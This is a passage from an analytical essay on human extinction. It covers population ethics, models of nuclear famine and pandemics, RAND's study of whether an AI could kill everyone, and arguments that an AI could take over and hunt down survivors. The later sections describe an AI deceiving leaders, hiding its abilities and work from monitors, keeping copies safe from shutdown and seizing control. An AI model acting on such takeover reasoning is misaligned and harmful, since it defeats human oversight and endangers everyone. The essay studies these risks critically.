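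The zebra result is harder to interpret. People may care about zebras mainly as a species but about humans as individuals, in which case their answers reflect a moral view rather than a failure of attention. The wonderful-future result has a different limitation, because participants were told to assume most of what Parfit's argument requires, including recovery. It shows that most people accept his conclusion given those assumptions, but not that they believe the assumptions.

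Most people think human extinction would be bad. Schubert and colleagues asked a separate sample of 183 Americans, and 78% said so. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found lower figures for extinction within the next hundred years. Between 66% and 70% of participants in the United States and China called it bad, 7–9% called it good and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. The first two are close to Parfit's, which suggests that people can care about the lost future without thinking that it outweighs billions of deaths.

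### People who will never exist

Some philosophers deny that it is a loss when a possible person is never born. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. Anyone who accepts this can ignore all 10¹⁶ future lives, so killing the last 83 million people would be bad mainly because of those 83 million deaths.

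Parfit's non-identity problem shows that the strict version of this view has trouble with more ordinary choices. Suppose a government adopts a policy of reckless pollution. The policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two the population consists of people who would not have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, the pollution has not made any of them worse off, so the strict view gives no grounds for complaint on their behalf, which most people find hard to accept.

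Some arguments against extinction also hold on a person-affecting view. People alive now want their children, languages and unfinished work to outlast them, and Bostrom points out that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences of this kind. The argument from achievement also holds, unless science and art matter only because somebody benefits from them. According to Coghlan, the philosopher R. M. Hare held roughly that view of science and art.

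A related principle is the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is wrong to create a miserable life but that there is no moral reason to create a happy one merely because it would be happy. Someone who accepts the asymmetry will think that extinction is a smaller loss than Parfit supposed, but may fear a permanent dystopia even more than he would, because a worldwide tyranny could produce billions of miserable people in every generation, while an empty world would contain none. Greaves likewise expects people who doubt that extinction would be very bad to still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

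### A future that may be short

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) accepts that future people count but questions how many there will be. Bostrom and others say both that humanity faces a high risk of existential catastrophe and that reducing this risk has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that the first claim undermines the second, because a species in constant danger is unlikely to have a long future.

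The simplest version of the argument treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, and humanity has the same probability *r* of dying out in every century, including this one. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, the future has an expected value of only four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand centuries if the risk stays at 0.1%.

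Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and everything that can be expected to follow. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk means there is more to prevent this century, but also that the people saved will probably lose the future to a later disaster, and these two effects cancel out. Thorstad also tries a model in which the value of a century grows steadily. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 500 centuries at today's value if the risk is 0.02% per century, but only half a century if it is 20%.

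The challenge also applies to Parfit's comparison. If the survivors of a 99% war needed five centuries to rebuild and faced a 20% risk of extinction in each, they would have only a 33% chance of surviving long enough to do so (0.8⁵). Setting aside the value of their lives in the meantime, *p* would be about a third, so the 99% war would destroy more of the expected future than killing the survivors would.

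One way to avoid this result is to argue that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, an idea known as the time of perils. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century ever after, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century, because humanity is very unlikely to survive the whole period. Thorstad examines the hope that humanity will become wiser and an economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, but doubts that either is strong enough to support such a large and lasting fall in risk.

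However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example if a single system took control of civilisation and could manage the other risks. That is a serious gap when the danger is AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superintelligence is a one-off transition rather than a danger that recurs every century. If humanity survives the transition, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, much of the risk may disappear. The reply gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, but acknowledges that this estimate is subjective. A 5% chance of the future that Thorstad valued at 160 centuries is still worth eight centuries, 80 times as much as the same cut in risk is worth in the simplest model.

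Thorstad's argument is a stronger objection to the largest estimates of what would be lost in extinction. Even at a risk of 0.01% per century, humanity could expect to last about a million years, a thousandth of the time that Parfit had in mind. With a billion people alive at once, there would be about 10¹³ future lives instead of 10¹⁶. That is still more than a thousand for every person alive today, so Parfit's judgement can hold without an astronomical number of future lives. But it holds only if the danger falls soon, and nobody knows whether it will.

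### Going extinct and being extinct

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as people distinguish dying from being dead. A person can fear a painful death without fearing non-existence, or fear both. Torres applies the distinction to AI in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) and describes three positions.

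People who hold an equivalence view think extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in causing it. Those who hold a further-loss view, including Parfit and Bostrom, think the absence of humanity afterwards is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think the absence of humanity would be an improvement, although most of them strongly oppose killing anyone to achieve it.

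The three positions lead to different judgments when the method of extinction changes. Torres imagines an AI that attacks people with drones and pathogens, one that kills everyone instantly, and one that uses sound arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children.

| How the AI brings about extinction | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| It kills everyone violently | Terrible, because of the suffering and deaths | Terrible, and the lost future makes it worse still | Terrible while it happens, with a better state afterwards |
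| It kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Very bad if death harms the person who dies | Very bad, because the whole future is still lost | Wrong as a killing, with a better state afterwards |
| It persuades everyone to stop having children | Not bad, if people choose freely | Very bad, even though nobody dies early | Good |

The last row is the hardest case for Parfit's side. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted its consequence and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Many people will think this cannot be a crime if everybody freely agrees to it. But the equivalence view also implies that humanity's peaceful disappearance would not be a loss even if a million happy years were certain to lie ahead. The participants who sided with Parfit when Schubert and colleagues described a wonderful future would probably find that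 hard to believe.

Torres favours the equivalence view, with some qualifications, but thinks extinction can differ from other disasters in more than its death toll. In most disasters, people can take comfort in thinking that their families, or at least other people, will live on. If they knew that everyone was about to die, they would lose this comfort, and their despair would add to the suffering. This extra harm depends on people having time to understand what is happening, so a slow extinction could cause a great deal of it and a sudden attack almost none.

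Pro-extinctionists also question whether the future would be good. Parfit himself was not certain that it would be. Mogensen reports that in the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit wrote only that humanity's descendants "might" make the future very good. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, because every life contains suffering. Others point to the animals that humans kill and mistreat. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) considers the view that no amount of happiness can make up for an hour of torture. If that is right, it might be best to let an asteroid hit the Earth and kill everyone at once.

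That last argument depends on a very strong premise, which implies that a world with a trillion happy people and one hour of torture is worse than an empty one. Benatar also accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children, so his position gives an AI attack much less support than it first appears to.

### Eight billion deaths

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that it would be terrible for an AI to kill all humans against their will. Equivalence theorists object to the deaths and suffering, while further-loss theorists also object to the loss of humanity's future. Most pro-extinctionists reject the killing too, even if they think a world without people would be better. There are few exceptions. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus hold that death does not harm the person who dies, so they might not object to a painless, instant extinction. The Gaia Liberation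 Front, a radical environmental group, has argued for killing everyone to protect the rest of nature.

For everybody else, the deaths alone would be the largest harm in history, at about a hundred times the highest estimate for the Second World War. Bostrom argues, without any theory of future generations, that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, it would be strange for killing everyone to be acceptable. In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres dismisses the loss of a high-tech utopia as a reason for concern but still thinks people should care about extinction, because they and everyone they love would die.

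The disagreement about the future matters more when people compare one danger with another. A 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance of killing everyone both come to 83 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only deaths should consider them about equally serious, but someone who agrees with Parfit should consider the 1% chance of extinction far worse, as long as the survivors of the smaller disaster would probably recover.

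This way of thinking can lead to alarming conclusions. Truthdig reports that somebody asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence. He replied that enough people should survive to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply. Parfit's comparison does not by itself support such a trade, because he was ranking outcomes, not saying what anyone may do to bring them about. A person can believe that extinction is far worse than a war that kills billions and still think it wrong to start the war. Bostrom presents avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb and says there are other moral ends.

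## Models of nuclear war, pandemics and climate disaster, with and without AI

Parfit imagined a nuclear war that killed 99% of humanity. In the worst case in recent models of nuclear famine, most people starve within two years, but a billion or more survive. For disasters that have never happened, such models are the best guide to *Q*, the chance that at least some humans survive. Nearly all describe disasters that nobody directs once they have begun. In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, asked how much would change if an AI were trying to kill everyone.

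### Famine after a nuclear war

In a nuclear war, hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send up black smoke, and some of the soot might rise above the weather into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. It would spread around the world and block sunlight for years, making the surface colder, darker and drier and reducing harvests. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) estimates that about 6 billion people would starve after a war between the United States and Russia.

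In 2022, Robock, Xia and other colleagues estimated more than 5 billion deaths by linking models of the climate, crops, fisheries and livestock. They started with a chosen quantity of soot already in the stratosphere. A climate model calculated the resulting sunlight, temperature and rainfall, and crop and fishery models used those conditions to calculate harvests and catches. The researchers then added up the food each country would have in the second year, after its stored food had run out, assuming that countries no longer traded food. They divided each total into rations of 1,911 kilocalories a day, their estimate of the least a person needs, and counted everyone without a ration as dead by the end of that year.

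The five smaller scenarios in the table are wars between India and Pakistan. In the largest, the United States and its allies fight Russia.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Deaths from the explosions | Deaths from famine | Famine deaths as a share of the 2010 population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
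| 27 million tonnes | 250 (more powerful) | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 (more powerful still) | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

All but the smallest war would meet the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. In the largest, the air over farmland would cool by almost 15°C at the worst point, and the main crops would yield about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years. A fifth of the world's people would still have enough to eat in the second year. If nobody killed in the explosions was also counted as starving, about a billion people would remain.

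The rise from 5 to 6 billion deaths probably reflects a larger population rather than a higher predicted death rate. The 2022 study used the population of 2010, and in its scenario where households waste no food, 76% of people starve. Applied to 8 billion people, that rate gives about 6.1 billion deaths.

Much of the death toll depends on how people respond. Stopping trade would leave about 5% of the world unfed even with normal harvests. That is more than the smallest war leaves unfed in the table, which assumes that people eat half of the grain that would otherwise go to animals. The war with 47 million tonnes of soot kills 2.5 billion people in the table, but there would be enough food for everyone after that war if countries shared it equally, wasted nothing and gave people all of the animal feed.

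*Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) reports later modelling in which trade, aid and rapid changes in food production prevent many, and possibly all, of the famine deaths. The changes include moving crops to warmer places, farming seaweed and growing protein in industrial tanks. Jehn, who wrote the piece with help from a charity that works on such foods, thinks cooperation would be a bigger obstacle than physical limits. Cooperation could easily fail, since countries blocked one another's food supplies during the far smaller rice crisis of 2007–2008.

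The model also leaves out several factors that would worsen the famine. Robock and colleagues mention the loss of transport, fertiliser, seeds, labour and social order, as well as radioactive fallout. Jehn cites an estimate that shortages of fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies could cut production by up to 70%, partly on top of the losses from the cold. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, though this seems to matter only after the most severe wars. The evidence for this comes from Penn State researchers, who simulated maize at 38,572 locations with up to 165 million tons of soot, according to PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable*.

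### The dispute over soot

None of these famines would happen if the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether that much would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, mostly do not. According to Jehn, estimates of how much of a modern city would burn range from too little for any nuclear winter to enough to guarantee one.

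*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies report requested by Congress, reviews existing evidence and includes no new modelling. It finds that past city fires may be a poor guide to fires in a nuclear war because building materials have changed, and that nobody knows how well rubble burns or how much soot rain would wash out. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the worst case in the famine model, because it assumes that countries would use only half of their weapons. It concludes that uncertainties compound at each step, from the choice of targets to the behaviour of food markets, and rule out precise estimates of the outcome.

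Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, because a country that would starve after its own successful attack has less use for a large arsenal. That is a reason to check their work rather than dismiss it, but Jehn points out that Los Alamos has not made its data and code easily available, which makes checking difficult. Critics have also accused Robock's group of making pessimistic assumptions. Many of the famine studies rely on the same few climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

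The dispute could change the expected death toll by billions, but it changes the risk of extinction much less. Most people outside the target areas would still have harvests if the laboratories are right, and more than a billion people would probably live through the second year even if Robock and Xia are right. Extinction would have to come from something that the models leave out or treat too crudely. They could be missing something, because most of the simulations stop after 15 to 20 years and scientists have done little modern research on the effects on ecosystems.

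### Why pandemics leave survivors

To kill everyone, a disease would have to infect every person and then kill every person it infected. Even infecting everyone is difficult. Suppose that each early case passes the disease to *R* other people, that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and that nobody catches it twice. As the epidemic grows, more and more of the people whom a sick person meets have already had the disease, and it dies out before it has reached the whole population. The share *s* who never catch it is the solution below 1 of

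*s* = e^(−*R*(1 − *s*)).

With *R* = 2, about 20% of people escape infection. With *R* = 5, the figure is 0.7%, which is still 58 million people. If the disease with *R* = 5 killed 90% of those who caught it, about 880 million people would survive, most of them by recovering from infection.

This simple model probably understates the number of survivors, because people in remote places meet few outsiders and frightened people cut themselves off, as American Samoa did in 1918.

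Very deadly diseases also tend to change. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains soon took over because the rabbits they infected lived longer and had more time to pass on the virus. The surviving rabbits also had more resistant offspring, and Australia still has many rabbits today.

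Disease can nevertheless wipe out a species that lives in only one place. Maclear's rat, found only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, died out within a few years of ship rats arriving around 1900, and DNA from museum specimens suggests that a parasite carried by the ship rats killed it. Humans are much safer in this respect because they live on every continent and thousands of islands.

Those reasons for confidence about natural pandemics apply less well to a pathogen that somebody has designed as a weapon. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, but a designer might want to kill as many people as possible.

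### How often nature could cause extinction

The age of the human species puts a rough limit on all natural risks together, including any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall set out the argument in 2019. If natural causes have a probability *μ* of ending humanity in any one year, the chance of lasting *T* years is

(1 − *μ*)^*T* ≈ e^(−*μT*).

*Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%. So the natural risk is very probably below 1 in 14,000 a year and likely below 1 in 87,000, or roughly 0.1% per century.

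Survivorship bias is a concern here too. Other mammals provide a check, because people can study those species whether or not they survived. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests an even lower annual risk than the human record does.

A natural event might still kill everyone, despite the low rate. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the Earth has had cataclysms that might wipe out humans if they happened now, though they are very rare.

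The same calculation is almost useless for newer dangers, and there is no record to base it on for superintelligence, which people have never lived with. They have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, but they would have had a 45% chance of surviving that long even if the annual risk of extinction had been 1%.

### Refuges and recovery

The survivors of a global disaster would most likely live in a refuge, a place or community isolated enough to escape what kills most people elsewhere. Islands are the usual candidates. Jehn lists research by Boyd and Wilson on how islands might withstand many effects of a nuclear winter, and a separate study of whether New Zealand could feed itself on frost-resistant crops. In the 2022 famine model, Australia has enough food even after the largest war because its wheat still grows well in the cooler weather, and New Zealand does better than most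 countries. Both countries would escape the blasts in the National Academies scenarios, where all the targets are in the Northern Hemisphere.

Islands have weaknesses too. Jehn cites studies of how farming on an island nation depends on imported fuel and how New Zealand would lose access to medicines if trade collapsed. Large numbers of refugees might also arrive. A place that is safe from one disaster may be a poor shelter from another. For example, a fishing village could keep out a pandemic by turning boats away, but turning boats away would not help if the fish died.

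Multiple refuges help most when they do not all fail for the same reason. If 20 refuges each have an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is about one in a million. If a shared cause means they either all fail or all survive, that chance is 50%. A hazard that changes conditions everywhere is therefore much more dangerous than one that kills the same number of people but misses some places at random. An adaptive threat could also be more dangerous, because it could use what it learned at one refuge against the next.

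The number of survivors needed to revive the species depends partly on genetics. A population with *N* breeding adults loses about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic diversity in each generation. With 50 breeding adults, the loss is 1% per generation and about 40% over 50 generations, enough for inbreeding to become a serious problem. With 5,000, it is only 0.5% over the same period. Small groups are also vulnerable to bad luck, such as a failed harvest or a run of deaths in childbirth. The RAND researchers thought that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. That assumes they live close enough together to have children, which they would not if they were scattered over six continents.

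Survivors could live on stored food at first. According to research that Jehn cites, the world stores enough to feed everyone for about nine months. If 1% of people survived, these stores could in principle last them 75 years. Much of the food would spoil long before then, and some would be burned or out of reach, but even a few years' supply would give people time to learn to farm. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered such cases in 2020 and judged that the collapse of civilisation was unlikely to lead directly to extinction, even after very heavy losses.

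Humans could survive a catastrophe and farm for thousands of years without rebuilding an industrial civilisation. There is no past case from which to estimate their chances of rebuilding one. Those chances would affect how much of the future remained in Parfit's comparison, but human extinction is a narrower question, which depends on whether anything would kill the last communities.

### What RAND found

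Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published their RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025, and Vermeer described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They did not count the collapse of society or the death of most people as extinction. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

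The team first considered nuclear weapons. If an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, it still could not hit everyone directly, and there would be too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Even if it attacked the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team concluded that some people would probably survive.

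The comparison with the asteroid is weaker support than it may seem, since a smaller disaster could still kill every human. The famine model is more helpful. Between its two largest scenarios, the number of weapons rises almost ninefold but the soot only about threefold, so launching the rest of the world's warheads might add proportionally less soot. The National Academies report also says the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. These are extrapolations, but they agree with RAND's conclusion.

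An AI could still cause a nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists three ways the study considered. A government might give AI a role in its launch decisions. An AI might deceive leaders with propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might gain control of nuclear systems without permission. The researchers were reassured only about extinction, and their finding is consistent with a war that kills billions of people.

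The researchers worried more about pandemics. In Scientific American, Vermeer says that engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected, and that an AI could help them spread quickly around the world. But communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening, and the AI would have to reach those people or kill them in some other way. Vermeer calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat". The researchers are more cautious in the study itself, which The Sociable quotes, saying they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

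In the third case, climate change, the team did not think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people would move to places that were still habitable, even if that meant the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI arranged to produce enough of them and hid the work from international monitors, the Earth could become too hot for humans everywhere. This would take less gas, by mass, than the plastic people make each year.

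This is the only one of the three cases in which the physical process alone might kill everyone. Nuclear winter would leave some countries with food and a pandemic would miss some communities, but this kind of extreme heat would affect all refuges at once. The researchers call it "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. They also say AI's contribution is unclear, because people could make the gases without it.

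The study therefore weakened the hypothesis but did not clearly refute it. The team described a disaster that could kill everyone, but did not show that AI would cause it. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario about a machine that does not exist can hardly be conclusive. In Scientific American, Vermeer summarized the result by writing that "it is not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone.

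### The four requirements

The researchers identified four things an AI would need in order to cause human extinction:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover its plan in time
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

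Vermeer says an AI without all four would fail. He also thinks somebody could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He notes that developers are already making AI more autonomous and have seen it scheme and deceive.

A list like this can make extinction look less likely than it is. If each requirement had a 10% chance of being met, and the four were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be 1 in 10,000. But they are probably not independent, because an AI that is good at deceiving people could use that skill to gain control of physical systems, and with enough of those it could build the machines it needed to manage without people. If the first requirement had a 10% chance and each of the others then had a 50% chance, the chance of meeting all four would be 1.25%, which is 125 times as high. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but anyone who multiplies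 such probabilities has to state how much the requirements depend on each other.

Of the four requirements, operating without people is probably the hardest for AI to meet at present. AI systems run in data centres that need electricity, spare parts and repair crews. According to The Sociable, in the study's pandemic scenario this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, and the AI would stop working before it could find the remaining survivors. Robots capable of maintaining the data centres and their supplies would remove this dependence on people.

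Some routes to extinction may not require an AI to survive without human maintainers. The Sociable gives three minimum capabilities for the warming scenario: an objective to cause extinction, the ability to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing, and the ability to hide its actions. Survival without maintainers is probably left out because gases that last for centuries would go on heating the Earth even if the AI stopped running. An AI that did not care about its own survival could therefore be dangerous earlier than the full list suggests.

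An AI might also cause human extinction without having it as an objective. The RAND researchers argue that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, since each would take a long and deliberate effort against human resistance. That is reasonable for an attack with nuclear weapons or pathogens, but it doesn't cover the possibility that people die as a by-product of something else, as in ÓhÉigeartaigh's example of an AI that alters the environment and is indifferent to humans. The researchers said that warming on the necessary scale had to be intentional because the AI would have to hide it from people, but an AI that people could no longer stop would not need to hide it.

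### Testing one method at a time

RAND's approach has three advantages. Vermeer and colleagues asked what would happen to the last few thousand people, which *Q* depends on, whereas many warnings about AI go straight from a very capable system to the death of everyone. The team also named requirements that other people can watch for, such as robots that can run a power station without help. Because they assumed a hostile AI, their findings do not depend on any theory of what goals AI systems will have.

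For the same reason, the study cannot give a probability of extinction. It examines whether an attack could work if an AI attempted one, but an overall figure would also depend on how likely an AI is to have such an objective and the power to act on it. Readers who accept everything in the study can therefore still disagree about the risk, thinking it negligible if they believe AI will never seek to harm people, or being very worried if they expect hostile superintelligence.

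The more serious weakness is that the team examined its three methods separately. The Sociable quotes the researchers as acknowledging that a capable adversary "might choose to employ multiple methods together". A combination might kill people who would have survived any one method alone. The survivors of a first disaster would also have fewer doctors, less food and worse communications when the next one came. The researchers warn that, for this reason, a population large enough to recover could still face a high risk of extinction.

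Suppose that each of three disasters would have a 99% chance of leaving survivors if it struck a healthy world. If they were independent and society recovered fully between them, the chance that at least one caused extinction would be about 3%. If they came in quick succession, and the chance of survival fell to 90% for the second and 50% for the third, the chance of extinction would be about 55%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them with real ones, but the example shows why we can't conclude that three disasters together would probably not cause extinction just because each one alone probably wouldn't.

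The study also covers only known methods. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three. People before 1938 could have listed every weapon they knew of and still left out the atomic bomb, because nobody had discovered nuclear fission. A superintelligence might likewise find a method that human experts have missed.

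That objection is fair, but if the method can be anything at all, no study could ever count as evidence against the danger. One reader of the reply asked for a concrete example of a strategy that RAND had overlooked. An unknown method would still face physical limits, since it would need energy and materials and would have to reach people in mines, submarines and polar stations. RAND's results are best read as a minimum, because they cover only what an AI might do with tools that people already understand.

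The reply also argues that an AI could take control by force without first killing everyone, and that the isolated communities that protect humanity in RAND's scenarios would then face rule by an AI rather than an attack.

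## The argument that a system able to kill everyone could do it systematically

Some people survive in RAND's scenarios because the disaster never reaches them or ends before it kills them. An adaptive threat might keep pursuing survivors, and several writers on AI risk conclude that an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity could also kill the last of them.

Different writers give different parts of the argument. Put together, it has five premises about a future AI system:

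1. It can overpower any organised resistance.
2. It can find survivors wherever they are.
3. It can repeat its efforts, and change its methods when they fail.
4. It does not need people for anything, including its own maintenance.
5. Nothing limits how long it can go on.

The list overlaps with RAND's four requirements but leaves out any objective to cause extinction, because the argument is only about what an AI could do.

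*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025, illustrates how the premises fit together. In it, an AI fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels while people are still alive. In 2030 it kills most of them with biological weapons, and drones then hunt down the few survivors in bunkers and submarines. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, quotes and disputes this passage in *My response to AI 2027* (2025).

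### Overpowering organised resistance

AISafety.info, a website where specialists and volunteers answer questions about AI risk, compares a conflict with a superintelligence to a game of chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. *AI can win a conflict against us* explains that a player would have to be as good as Carlsen to predict his moves, but anyone can predict that his moves will be better than theirs. The real world offers so many possible strategies that people could likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how.

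But chess players start with equal forces. A chess program that starts with only its king and pawns will lose to a decent amateur, however good its moves are. People would control the power stations, the factories and most of the weapons at the start of a conflict with AI. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher, similarly argues in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that military and government structures have evolved over decades, and that nobody can just drop a superintelligent computer into them.

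In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky expects people to hand over much of this control themselves, because using AI is profitable. He also thinks AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In his example, one system can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and recruit human allies to keep some of those computers safe from shutdown.

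If each copy needed ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, there would still be tens of millions of them. His assumption that the copies all work together against people matters more than his assumption about computing power. Hundreds of millions of copies would not act as a single force if they served rival companies or reported one another's plots. Karnofsky assumes they cooperate in order to ask what would follow, so his example isn't evidence that they would.

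People might also notice the danger in time. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. But a civil war divides a population, whereas almost everyone would have a reason to oppose an AI that threatened them all.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, thinks an AI would hide its abilities until it was ready. MIRI's *The Problem* adds that the AI could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. If it made 20 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because people who discovered one would look for the others.

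### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory claims that an AI could take control without first killing everyone, and gives an example from the Second World War. In May 1940 German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once in control, the Observatory argues, an AI with the goal of killing everyone could do so by any means and over any length of time.

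The percentage leaves out about 2,300 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting that month, but including them raises it only to about 0.04%. The choice of country makes a much bigger difference. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the same war, roughly a seventh of its population, and never surrendered.

The Dutch commanders surrendered because they expected it to save lives. People would have no such reason to surrender if they knew that an AI intended to kill them all, so the AI would have to hide its intention or form it after the surrender. People who don't accept a surrender can also keep fighting. The Dutch government went into exile in London, and the Dutch colonies in Asia stayed in the war.

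The occupation that followed is better evidence for the Observatory's argument than the bombing. The Nazis used Dutch population records to find Jews, and murdered about 102,000 of the country's 140,000. Nearly all of them died after the Dutch army had stopped fighting and their state could no longer protect them. Thousands of others survived in hiding, helped by neighbours, until Allied armies arrived. After an AI takeover, there might be no outside army to rescue survivors, and the neighbours would be in danger too.

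The Observatory's argument is therefore a serious problem for the view that isolated communities would save humanity. But the AI would still face the difficulty of first winning control and then keeping it for as long as the killing takes.

### A toy model of the search

A simple model shows why repeated attempts matter. Suppose that 1,000 refuges survive an initial attack and that an AI then searches for them in rounds. In each round it has a 90% chance of eliminating each refuge that remains, independently of the others. The chance that no refuge is left after *k* rounds is

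(1 − 0.1^*k*)^1000.

The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Rounds | Refuges left on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

After one round of searching, about a hundred communities are still alive, but five more equally effective rounds make extinction almost certain. Vermeer allowed for repeated attempts in Scientific American when he wrote that an AI would need "follow-up actions" after society began to collapse.

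The result depends on the 90% staying the same, and it probably wouldn't. The AI would find the easiest refuges first, and the remaining survivors would learn to hide. If the chance of elimination halved each round, from 90% to 45% to 22.5% and so on, about 34 of the 1,000 refuges would survive however long the search went on. If it fell more slowly, to 45% in the second round, 30% in the third and 22.5% in the fourth, the AI would eventually find everyone, but reaching a 99.9% chance of success would take about 380,000 rounds, or over 30,000 years at one round a month.

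A few very good hiding places could also change the outcome. Suppose that 990 of the refuges are as easy to eliminate as before, but the AI has only a 5% chance per round of eliminating each of the other ten. After six rounds, the chance that nobody survives is less than 1 in 500,000. The AI would now need about 180 rounds to have a 99.9% chance of killing everyone.

Survivors might multiply during a slow search. A population that grows by 2% a year takes about 116 years to grow tenfold. If the number of refuges grew at the same rate, an AI that eliminated 90% of them in each round would need rounds less than about 116 years apart to ever finish.

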